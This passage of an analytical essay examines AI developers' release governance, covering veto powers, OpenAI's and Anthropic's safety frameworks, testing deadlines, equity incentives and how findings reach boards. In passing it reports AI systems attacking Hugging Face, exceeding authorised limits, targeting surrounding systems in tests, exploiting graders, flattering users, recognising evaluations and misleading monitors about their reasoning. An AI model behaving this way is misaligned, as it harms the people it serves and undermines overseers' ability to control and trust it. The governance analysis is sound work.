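The shortage of qualified people may be the hardest problem. Risk staff need to understand a model well enough to argue with its builders, and few people know both frontier AI and auditing. Schuett suggests training auditors in AI, training AI governance experts in auditing, and using AI to help both. But training takes time, and each evaluator who moves to an audit team leaves fewer people to build and test safeguards. Companies can begin by auditing their security systems and decision-making, which takes fewer AI specialists, but a board that received only those audits would still know little about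 how dangerous the model was.

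## Who can stop a release, on paper and in practice

A company can give its safety staff good access and include them in every meeting without giving them any power to stop a launch. Job titles don't show who has that power either, since a "head of safety" may be able to halt a release at one company but only raise objections at another.

### Advice, holds, vetoes and overrides

If a tester who can only give advice decides three days before a release that the model is too dangerous, they can write a memo, but the model goes out on schedule unless someone more senior acts on it.

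A tester who can impose a temporary hold can delay a launch until a condition is met, such as a repeat of the test. The strength of the hold depends on the rule for ending it. It may last only an afternoon if the launch manager can declare the problem solved. The tester effectively has a veto if the hold has no time limit and only the tester can lift it.

Someone more senior can overrule nearly every veto inside a company. A safety chief may be able to overrule a product manager but not the chief executive, and the chief executive may have to defer to the board. So it helps to ask whose decisions a particular veto can block.

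A company can also require an executive who overrides a safety objection to send the board signed, written reasons. This won't stop a determined executive, but it makes it hard to claim later that nobody gave a warning. If the directors receive the reasons before the release, they can still intervene.

The rules also have to cover what happens when nobody acts. If the safety chief doesn't answer an email about a release, the release is blocked when it needs the chief's signature but goes ahead when the chief has to object to stop it.

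### OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI has published enough of its rules for readers to follow a release decision from start to finish. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Its newer Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, for how the company decides on releases.

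Under OpenAI's procedure, staff test a model and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, reads the report and considers whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. For models that need safeguards, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways severe harm could happen, the protections against it and how well they work. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests or recommend stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the decision.

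| Role at OpenAI | Who has it | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the model | Staff who run the tests and write the reports | The conditions for release remain unmet |
| Recommend | The Safety Advisory Group, whose chair has the final say within it | The chief executive can decide anyway |
| Decide | The chief executive or a designee | The release has no approval |
| Review | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The decision stands |
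| Overrule | The board | The decision stands |

The advisory group advises leadership, but OpenAI specified that leadership can make decisions without it, so the group cannot "filibuster". The group does have the final say on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework. This matters because a model outside the framework doesn't need a Capabilities Report or a recommendation.

OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. The Frontier Governance Framework also requires the company to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable. These rules come close to requiring a record of any override, but they don't expressly require a chief executive who rejects the group's advice to respond to its reasons or to send that response to the board.

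In May 2024, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee of its board that could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Its leaders included Sam Altman, the chief executive, whose decisions it would presumably have to examine. In September it became an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Altman was no longer listed as a member.

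OpenAI's published accounts leave unclear how much the committee can do alone. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", with authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. In February 2025, OpenAI described the power to delay as the committee's own. The April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the committee review decisions and demand reports, and gives the board the power to reverse decisions.

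These descriptions are compatible if the committee can impose a hold and only the full board can reverse a decision. But directors trying to stop a launch the same evening would need to know whether they had to assemble the full board first.

The committee also has to hear about a problem in time. Company leadership briefs it on the safety evaluations for major releases, but the committee also has regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams. That contact partly addresses Caputo's worry that the board gets its information from people the chief executive appointed. In the European Union, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited also oversee these risks, but the governance framework doesn't specify whether they could stop a European release that the American company wanted.

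By November 2026, OpenAI was writing that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. That is looser than the 2025 rule, under which the group reviews every deployment in scope. The new wording may only reflect the many smaller decisions made between training and release, which would be too many for one committee to review.

OpenAI has some rules that stop a model if nobody acts. Its staff are supposed to pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a serious alarm within 30 minutes. In September, it proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues, so a missing document would be enough to stop the run, but it was still working on a framework to codify the idea. The board has no equivalent rule for releases, where the chief executive's decision stands unless the directors reverse it.

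The Preparedness Framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to confirm this rigorously, announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. A competitor's release could therefore allow OpenAI to release a model it had rightly held back.

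OpenAI may change these rules. Constantin reported on 18 August 2026 that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

### Anthropic and other developers

Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the responsible scaling officer and the chief executive judged a model's safeguards together. This gave the officer a stronger position than OpenAI gives its advisory group. The officer could block a release if both had to agree, but was only a senior adviser if the chief executive prevailed in a disagreement. Before proceeding with a model, the two had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

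Anthropic's most unusual safeguard is its trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company. According to Caputo, their power was designed to grow until they could determine the company's overall direction. They exercise that power mainly by choosing directors, so the trust could help replace a board that kept approving reckless releases, but this is a slow way to deal with a release only days away. Caputo also cites the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita, who doubts that structures like Anthropic's and OpenAI's can restrain the profit motive.

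Other developers' frameworks from 2025 assigned the decision to different groups. Google DeepMind's relied on corporate governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, to approve plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities. At Meta, researchers, product staff and other reviewers examined the remaining risk, and a leadership team then approved the model, asked for more testing or required more safeguards. xAI assigned "risk owners" to particular dangers. These arrangements all involve senior people, which helps when stopping a release is expensive, but if one leadership team approves both the launch date and the safety decision, none of its members has the job of disagreeing.

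### Two releases that went ahead

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 in India, then confirmed that it had run the test without the board's prior review.

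The safety board's approval was meant to be compulsory, but the board couldn't refuse a release it didn't know about. According to Kokotajlo, it also did nothing to stop the wider launch once it found out. A stricter rule would have changed little unless someone had also controlled the technical means of switching the model on.

In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off in a planned update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the automated tests looked good and users who tried it liked it. The new version flattered people excessively and encouraged their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company later admitted that the launch was a mistake and that its pre-release tests had not measured this kind of flattery.

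The testers were unlikely to veto a model because it felt slightly off. A hold of a few days would have suited the evidence better, giving someone time to work out what was bothering them and build a test for it. Instead, their unease was treated as advice and weighed against many favourable numbers.

OpenAI could undo the mistake because GPT-4o ran on its own servers. Three months later, a week before the planned launch, it delayed a model that people would be able to download and run themselves. In a post quoted by The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*, Altman said the company needed more safety tests because once a model's weights are out, "they can't be pulled back".

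### The holds on Astra

By August 2026, OpenAI's safety staff reported to the head of research through Amelia Glaese. OpenAI then stopped work on several models, although critics of that arrangement had feared that nobody in it would be willing or able to stop one.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for work that could execute code or involved tools with internet access. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it later introduced a more limited and secure way to run code, and reviewed each workload before letting it resume. It moved safety and alignment work to the secured environments first. These restrictions were in addition to the two-week training pause and the longer hold on its largest planned run.

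OpenAI announced on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level. The same day, it paused internal activities that involved the model but did not yet meet the company's strengthened security controls. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

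Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the Preparedness Framework, but the framework is stricter than what OpenAI did. For a model with Critical hacking ability, OpenAI's guideline was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new controls.

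OpenAI could fairly reply that it had not yet established that Astra was Critical, and that it allowed work to continue only where the new controls were in place. But OpenAI wrote those controls itself at short notice and judged whether its own teams met them. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting the framework 11 days after the Astra announcement.

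OpenAI tied the end of the holds to conditions, which is better than tying it to a date. It restarted the large training run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, and continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. For the release, it tested whether Astra would attack the systems around it when given the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, targeted those systems in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

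These results support the decision to release Astra, though OpenAI raised its requirements for the training environment while the large run was already on hold. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it based them on the danger or on what its engineers could finish by the end of August. They also can't calculate how late Astra was, because OpenAI had not announced a release date before the hold.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

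On 28 September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI later said it needed more time, which sounds more like a delay than a cancellation.

The evidence that a research-led organisation can stop a model is stronger from GPT-6.1 Astra than from the August holds, because the reported problem came from OpenAI's own tests and outsiders would probably not have learned about it before the launch.

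OpenAI had recently stopped training its most advanced models after one of them reached the live internet, so releasing a successor with a known tendency to exceed its authority would have been awkward. The company might weigh the same test result differently after a year without such an incident.

### What the stops leave unproven

OpenAI has not made clear who ordered these stops. Its announcements of 7 August and 1 September use "we" throughout, and neither mentions the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. The company's rules gave the final decision to Altman or someone he designated. Altman publicly defended the August pause, writing that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

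Glaese, whom Business Today quoted on the stricter requirements, clearly helped enforce them, but her remarks don't show whether she could have kept the hold in place if Altman or her manager, Mark Chen, had wanted to lift it. The government doesn't seem to have ordered the hold, since a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

The stops show that a company that places safety under research can hold back a model when its leaders agree to, but not that anyone in the company can do so over their objections. To establish that, outsiders would need to know of at least one case in which a safety official objected to a release, the chief executive wanted to go ahead, and the model was held back.

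A veto is for occasions when researchers and executives don't care enough about safety to stop a release themselves. Supporters of the merger might say that a veto is the wrong thing to ask for, because they want both groups to care enough that nobody has to overrule anyone. That is a reasonable hope, and a stop that everyone accepts may be a sign of success.

OpenAI also delayed its downloadable model in 2025, a year before the merger, so the company could stop a release under the earlier structure too. The chief executive publicly explained the decision in both periods, and his attitude may have mattered more than where the safety staff were placed in the company.

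Comparing companies doesn't settle the question either, because a company that never stops a release may be careless or well prepared. Days before OpenAI announced its training pause, Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. Anthropic may have been right, since its models and safeguards differed from OpenAI's.

The public record is also lopsided. OpenAI itself announced the Astra holds, but companies have much less reason to announce that an executive overrode a safety objection and nothing went wrong. Without a record of overrides, outsiders cannot tell how often objections succeed.

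### A veto may change who gets the job

The drawback of giving safety chiefs a veto is that it makes the job more important, so the chief executive will take more care over who gets it. A chief executive who would gladly appoint a stubborn and perceptive critic to an advisory post may want someone more agreeable in a post that can cancel a product.

If ten models with serious problems came up for release over several years, a perceptive adviser without a veto might notice the problems in eight and persuade the chief executive to stop four of those releases. A more compliant safety chief with a veto might notice the problems in only three and stop all three, in which case the company would have been safer with the adviser.

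The veto would stop more releases than advice would if the compliant chief noticed five problems, or if the chief executive listened to the adviser only a quarter of the time. The veto is therefore most useful under a chief executive who ignores advice, but that chief executive also has the strongest reason to appoint someone who will never use it. A compliant appointee may also notice a problem and still decide not to object.

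The objection is strongest when the chief executive controls the appointment. Caputo proposes borrowing protections from independent government agencies such as the US Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms and can be removed only for cause. For OpenAI's Preparedness team and Safety Advisory Group, he suggests board ratification of appointments, protection against removal and a budget that doesn't depend on the company's growth.

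Board ratification is the mildest of these changes, because the chief executive could still choose every candidate. Having a committee of independent directors run the search would be stronger. Even then, the directors would need a more secure position than OpenAI's had in 2023, when most of them lost their seats after firing Altman.

A fixed term would help against a chief executive who is prepared to wait. Members of OpenAI's advisory group serve for one year, after which leadership may reappoint them, so a member who objects to a release in October may need the same leaders' goodwill in January. A fourteen-year term would be far too long in this field, since OpenAI has only existed since 2015. A single term of three or four years, with no reappointment, would cover many releases, and the safety chief would not have to please leadership to stay in the job. However, the company would have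 to keep a bad appointee for longer, and the safety chief would have to work to keep up with the technology.

Protection against dismissal is easy to get round if it covers only the safety chief. A company could keep the chief in post but move the testers to other teams, or give the computing power to someone else. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team without firing every member. The protection would also have to cover the staff, the budget and access to the models, and any change to these would need the board's consent.

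Caputo accepts that all this would slow a company down and take resources from other work. He thinks outside regulation would still be needed. Executives could reasonably add that a safety chief whom nobody can remove may mistakenly block a model that would have helped people.

A smaller power might avoid some of these problems. A company could let its safety chief hold any release for two weeks, with only the board able to lift the hold early. After the two weeks, the chief executive could go ahead with the release by sending the directors a signed answer to the objection. Two more weeks could have helped the testers who were uneasy about GPT-4o. The chief executive would also have less reason to look for a lenient safety chief, since a strict one could delay a product but not cancel it.

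## How deadlines, pay and careers affect safety work

Everyone at a company can see whether a model launched on time, but it is much harder to see how carefully the testers looked, because careless and careful tests can both end in a pass. People do more of what their employer rewards, and even a safety chief with a veto depends on testers having been careful.

### Rewarding what is easy to measure

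*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes what happens when an employee has several duties and the employer can measure only some of them well. One example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expect this to make teachers spend more time on the basic skills in the tests and less on encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, attention is limited, so spending time on one task makes it harder to spend more on another. A bigger reward for measurable work therefore draws effort away from other work. If an employer can't measure an essential task at all, the best contract may be a flat wage with no bonuses. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders extra for finishing a renovation on time, even though delays are common. A builder chasing the bonus would neglect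 details that aren't in the contract. The argument assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work for a flat wage.

A small example shows how strong the effect can be at an AI company. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from the article. Suppose a worker puts effort *s* into shipping a model and effort *h* into making it safe, at a personal cost of

½(*s*² + *h*²) + ½*sh*

The squared terms mean that each extra hour on a task is more tiring than the last. The final term means that effort on either task also makes the other more tiring. The worker earns a reward of 1 for each unit of shipping effort and 0.6 for each unit of safety effort, counting pay, promotion, praise and personal satisfaction. They add effort to each task until a little more would cost as much as it earned:

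*s* + ½*h* = 1

*h* + ½*s* = 0.6

In the solution, the worker puts effort *s* = 0.93 into shipping and *h* = 0.13 into safety. The reward for safety is 60% of the reward for shipping, but safety gets only about an eighth of the worker's effort. If the reward for safety fell to 0.5, the worker would put no effort into it.

A safety specialist with the same 0.6 reward and no shipping duties would choose *h* = 0.6, more than four times as much as the embedded worker. Distance from the builders may make the specialist's work less effective, but the embedded worker would achieve more only if the specialist's effectiveness fell below about 22% of the embedded worker's. If the company could reward both tasks at 1, the embedded worker would choose 0.67 and the specialist 1, and the break-even point would rise to 67%. A company therefore gains less from specialists as it gets better at rewarding safety.

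This comparison makes the specialist look better than they should, because someone else then has to build and release the product. It would be fairer to compare two embedded workers with one specialist and one full-time builder.

| Rewards for shipping and safety | Safety effort of one embedded worker | Safety effort of one specialist | Break-even effectiveness, one against one | Break-even effectiveness, two against two |
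|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.6 | 22% | 44% |
| 1 and 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 67% | 133% |

With equal rewards, the two embedded workers do more of both kinds of work, so the specialist would have to be a third more effective than they are to match them. The embedded workers have this advantage because, in the model's formula for effort, splitting effort between two tasks is less tiring than putting it all into one. Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly assume that an hour is equally tiring whatever the worker spends it on, which removes this advantage.

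A company can also get more safety work by reducing the reward for shipping. If it cut the shipping reward from 1 to 0.8 and left the safety reward at 0.6, the embedded worker's safety effort would double to 0.27. Few companies racing to release a model would like this remedy, but it doesn't require a better measure of safety.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice on dividing up jobs favours specialists. They find that an employer should give the tasks that are hardest to measure to one person and those that are easiest to measure to another, even if the two are equally able, and that the first person should have weaker financial incentives. They also find that two people should never share responsibility for the same task, which supports critics who say that making everyone responsible for safety leaves nobody responsible.

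They caution that their model lets an employer divide work in any way it likes, whereas quality often can't be separated from production. An engineer who chooses a model's training data, for example, is doing shipping work and safety work at once. The job-design model also leaves out tasks that make each other easier, and its result depends on that assumption. If safety work made shipping less tiring, so that the last term of the cost formula became −½*sh*, the embedded worker would choose a safety effort of 1.47, more than twice the specialist's 0.6.

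OpenAI's Greg Brockman in effect claimed this when he called safety, security and alignment almost the bottleneck to development. A strict safety gate can make the claim true. OpenAI's August pause did so for researchers who had to finish security work before restarting their experiments. Without such a gate, the original formula probably better describes what builders face in the last week before a launch.

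The example also treats safety as an amount of effort. It leaves out whether the worker reports an unwelcome result honestly, whether anyone acts on it, and how deadlines affect both.

### Testing to a launch date

In spring 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, under its new Preparedness Framework. According to a Washington Post investigation republished by the Sun Journal, the company's leaders had set a May launch date, and testers squeezed the evaluations into one week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the Post anonymously.

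A representative of the Preparedness team agreed that the schedule had been compressed but said that a week was enough to finish the tests. The team had prepared by doing practice runs and arranging for human evaluators in several cities. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

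Having a team whose main job was to assess danger didn't protect the tests from deadline pressure. The team did get one useful concession. In April its representative and company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A tester who found a problem could then ask for a different model, which is much easier than asking to cancel a launch. However, the plan couldn't help with problems that took longer than a week to find.

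Some problems take months to find. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate new models, instead of the months they once had. JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a repost of a news article about the report, says that eight people described the change. They had spent six months testing GPT-4 and found worrying capabilities only after two months. Sources also said that OpenAI had cut testing of o3, a reasoning model, to under a week because its release was near.

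Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that OpenAI pointed to automated tools and to tests on near-final models. Automation is a reasonable defence, since a computer can run tests overnight that once took a team several weeks, and testers who had already studied GPT-4 knew better where to look. But automated tests mostly detect problems that someone has already thought of. Testing near-final models is also a weak substitute for testing final ones when the last round of training can change what a model does.

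By July 2026, some outside testers had only days to test a model, when they had once had weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Several testers often shared one connection to a model, with a cap on how much each could use it, so they couldn't spend all of those days testing. The tests were also becoming harder to run. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, said that models were cheating more and learning to recognise when someone was evaluating them.

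A good hacking test can also be expensive. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp builds evaluations, said a harder version of one popular test would need previously unknown software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each. Funding isn't always enough, either. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said METR was struggling to hire enough researchers even though it had raised funds, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

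OpenAI describes its external testing more favourably. It says it has given outside testers early versions of models, some with fewer safeguards, and has let several organisations read a model's chain of thought. A tester can learn more from two days with such access than from two weeks with the public version. The number of days is therefore only a rough measure of how thorough a test was, though it's one of the few measures that outsiders can compare across models.

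One way to protect testing time is to set a minimum. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company register each saved version of a powerful new model with an auditor, then wait a set number of days before using it internally for anything but safety tests. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Managers would gain nothing by hurrying the testers, because the company couldn't use the model for other work any sooner. The rule wouldn't guarantee that anyone used the time well. A company that adopted it alone would also fall behind its rivals, which is presumably why the proposal has a legislature set the period.

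### Boeing's certification staff

Aviation shows more directly what happens to safety staff who work for the people they check. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf. Boeing pays these employees, and many have also done ordinary engineering work for managers who had to deliver an aircraft. Their duty to the FAA can therefore conflict with what their manager wants.

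After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives investigated how the aircraft had won approval. Its final report, published in 2020, cites a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the delegated staff perceived potential undue pressure and 29% were concerned about what would happen to them if they reported it.

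The survey doesn't show how many people gave in to the pressure, and it can't show that the pressure caused the crashes. It also has no comparison group of government inspectors, who might have complained about pressure too. But the 29% figure should worry anyone who relies on staff to speak up, because a company whose employees are afraid to report pressure will tend to underestimate it.

Boeing later changed how it managed these employees. An expert panel convened by the FAA reported in 2024 that the new structure left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation, which is some evidence that reporting lines matter. The panel also found that retaliation remained possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide who is laid off first. An AI company could make the same mistake by giving its testers a new manager while letting the old one influence their pay.

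Boeing's staff had detailed legal requirements to apply and a regulator to report to, protections that AI testers mostly lack. But a good AI safety researcher can probably find another job more easily than an aircraft certification specialist whose main local employer is Boeing, and people who can leave find it easier to object.

### Shares and promotion

Employees who own part of the company have a financial interest in a launch even if their appraisals don't include a launch target. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, which could value the company at about $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, even a modest shareholding can be worth more than years of salary.

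A tester who owns $2 million of the company's shares would lose $100,000 on paper if they found a flaw that delayed its next model and news of the delay cut the share price by 5%. A builder with the same shares would lose the same amount. Because testing is a separate job, the tester still has no reason to spend time shipping features instead, as in the economists' model. But a separate job doesn't stop the shares from influencing their judgement when a result could mean either a dangerous model or a faulty test.

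The size of this effect depends on seniority. A junior tester can reasonably assume that one memo won't move the share price. The head of safety, who can delay a flagship product, probably owns more shares and has much more influence over their value.

Anthropic's rules on selling shares give employees who know their sale dates a personal reason to hope that bad news arrives later, though there's no public evidence that anyone there has delayed a finding for this reason. Mint reported that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must use plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, with a 60-day wait for many of them. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes further releases of shares shortly after the company announces its results.

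The plans also have an advantage for safety. An employee who learns of a serious problem can't rush to sell shares before the public hears about it. According to a wealth manager who advises Anthropic staff, this makes it easier for executives to discuss sensitive information with employees. Executives might also be more willing to share an alarming test result.

Owning shares can encourage caution, since a disaster would presumably lower their price. This works best for harms that fall on the company, such as a lawsuit or the loss of a large customer. But shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, and a catastrophe could do far more damage than that to people who own none. Someone who plans to sell soon also has little financial reason to worry about an accident after the sale.

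Promotion also tends to favor visible results. A builder can point to a successful model, but a safety researcher's best work may be preventing an accident, which is hard to demonstrate when applying for a better job. Publishing research or discovering a dramatic flaw will help a safety researcher's career. Repeatedly checking that a monitor still works probably won't, even if it prevents more harm.

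Careers also affect what people are willing to say. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but expressed fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger replied in public while holding that job, which is evidence that career concerns don't silence every employee. At OpenAI, the disputed dismissals of three safety researchers that autumn, whatever the reason for them, may have made colleagues more cautious.

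### Competitors

A company's leaders have their own reasons to hurry. Two rival developers may face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Both might prefer that both slow down, but each can win customers by carrying on if its rival slows down, and will lose customers by slowing down if its rival carries on. Each therefore has a reason to carry on whatever its rival does, and both end up going faster than either wanted.

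Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" by the end of July 2026. The signatories urged the US government to support an international framework that could slow development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. Executives who want an outside limit may be sincere, since a limit on everyone wouldn't make their own companies fall behind. But asking for one is also much easier than slowing down alone.

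Anthropic told prospective investors something similar in the document it filed before selling shares. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who reads the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company will bring in outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. Companies write these documents for investors and lawyers, so the tone may be a poor guide to how Anthropic's executives would respond to a frightening test result.

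Delays can be expensive. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as a year earlier. A delay that reduced one quarter's revenue by 1% would cost it $170 million, and customers who switched to a rival might not come back.

A company can still slow down when its competitors don't. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and held back GPT-6.1 Astra soon afterwards, while its competitors carried on. Competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage, but one with an unusually good model or a recent scandal may accept that. Developers can also respond to competition by loosening their safety frameworks, which changes what their safety teams are allowed to object to.

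### What employees told Axios in November 2026

In late November, soon after Anthropic's shares began trading, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI thought some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. It cited more than two dozen sources. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the sources described models that concealed how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models.

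Employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* adds that they thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. This second problem doesn't require greed, because an executive who hears about a model mainly through summaries and sales forecasts could make a reckless decision while believing it was careful.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson argued that a model can be dangerous even if only employees use it, and added that the company might delay or withhold releases "even when it costs us". Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic also delayed a recent model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, to strengthen its security.

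The delay is the most informative part of these replies because it is something Anthropic did. The companies commit to very little by saying "could" and "might." Neither company directly answered the charge that its leaders would choose profit, although it's hard to imagine a statement that would have settled the question.

The report is also limited as evidence, because two dozen people are a small share of the staff at two large companies and worried employees are more likely to talk to a journalist. In the published accounts, their fear about profit is a prediction about what executives will do, whereas the 2024 sources described a specific week of testing that had already happened. In the sources' favour, many of them probably own shares in the company they criticised, so they stood to lose money if people believed them.

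Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time in premarket trading on the day the report appeared. The timing doesn't show that the report caused the fall, but employees who were thinking of raising an alarm would have noticed the fall.

### Whether a separate team escapes these pressures

A standalone safety team mostly avoids one of these pressures because its members don't have launch targets of their own, so they don't have to choose between finishing a feature and running another test. In the economists' model, this can make a large difference to how much testing gets done, especially at a company that rewards safety poorly.

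The other pressures mostly reach the team through the chief executive and the share price. In 2024, OpenAI's leaders chose GPT-4o's launch date, and the safety staff had to fit their tests in before it. If the chief executive also decides the safety team's budget and its leader's next job, the team's members know they are delaying that person's launch, even though none of them works on the product. They also own the same shares as its developers and read the same news about competitors.

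A company could weaken the link between safety staff's pay and its share price by paying them in cash, or by letting them exchange their shares at a price fixed before testing begins. The board could set the pay of the head of safety and approve any bonus. These changes would make it harder to recruit safety staff when a company is growing quickly, because an engineer who moved to the safety team might miss large gains if the shares kept rising. The company would have to offer a very good salary or accept that some of its best people would not move.

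Members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust were chosen because they have no such stake in the company. But on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders and employees, who have the most to gain from a higher share price, can together overrule them.

Outside assessors have a similar problem even if they own no shares. Companies choose whether to let them test unreleased models, Chan told Axios, so "you have to stay on their good side". An assessor who publishes a harsh report may get access to the next model later, with a lower usage cap, or not at all.

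## Who gets to see what safety teams find

Someone who works on a model every day is usually the first to notice that it is misbehaving. Before the finding reaches the chief executive, the board, an outside assessor or the public, several people have to decide that it is worth passing on, and most of them will shorten it. A company with excellent testers and a board that can stop any release can still launch a dangerous model if the directors never hear about the result that mattered.

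### Reports and code changes

A standalone safety team usually can't change the model it is testing. If it finds that the model cheats, it has to persuade someone else to act, so it writes a memo describing what the model did, how often, and what the team recommends. Managers may ignore the memo, but it has a date and an author, and a director can ask for it two years later.

An engineer who runs the training and notices that the model is exploiting a badly written grader can correct the grader and restart the run the same morning. The only record may be a line in the code's history such as "tighten grader check". This is the right way to handle most bugs, since they don't need a written report. But if six teams each fix three or four problems like this in a month, the company has about 20 signs that its models are learning to cheat, and nobody has seen more than four of them.

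A company with embedded teams could require engineers to add a short entry to a shared log whenever they fix a problem that involved deception, evading a monitor or reaching an off-limits system. The engineer would record what the model did, how they noticed and what they changed, and someone outside the team would read the entries. Monitors could also send their alarms directly to the log, so the record wouldn't depend on a busy engineer deciding what was worth writing down.

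Engineers may write less candidly if they expect lawyers to read their logs. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company facing such a lawsuit has a greater need for notes but also a reason to keep fewer of them.

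Builders may receive a standalone team's report too late or be unable to do much with it. The team can help by giving them the examples that made the model fail and a test they can run on every later version. It can also send the report to the board and executives at the same time, so that one unhelpful manager can't suppress it.

### What reaches the board

OpenAI's directors have an unusual reason to want unwelcome findings. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions when they allowed the company to restructure. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the restructuring, says the most important one requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions. Directors can't do that properly if the summaries they receive leave out bad news.

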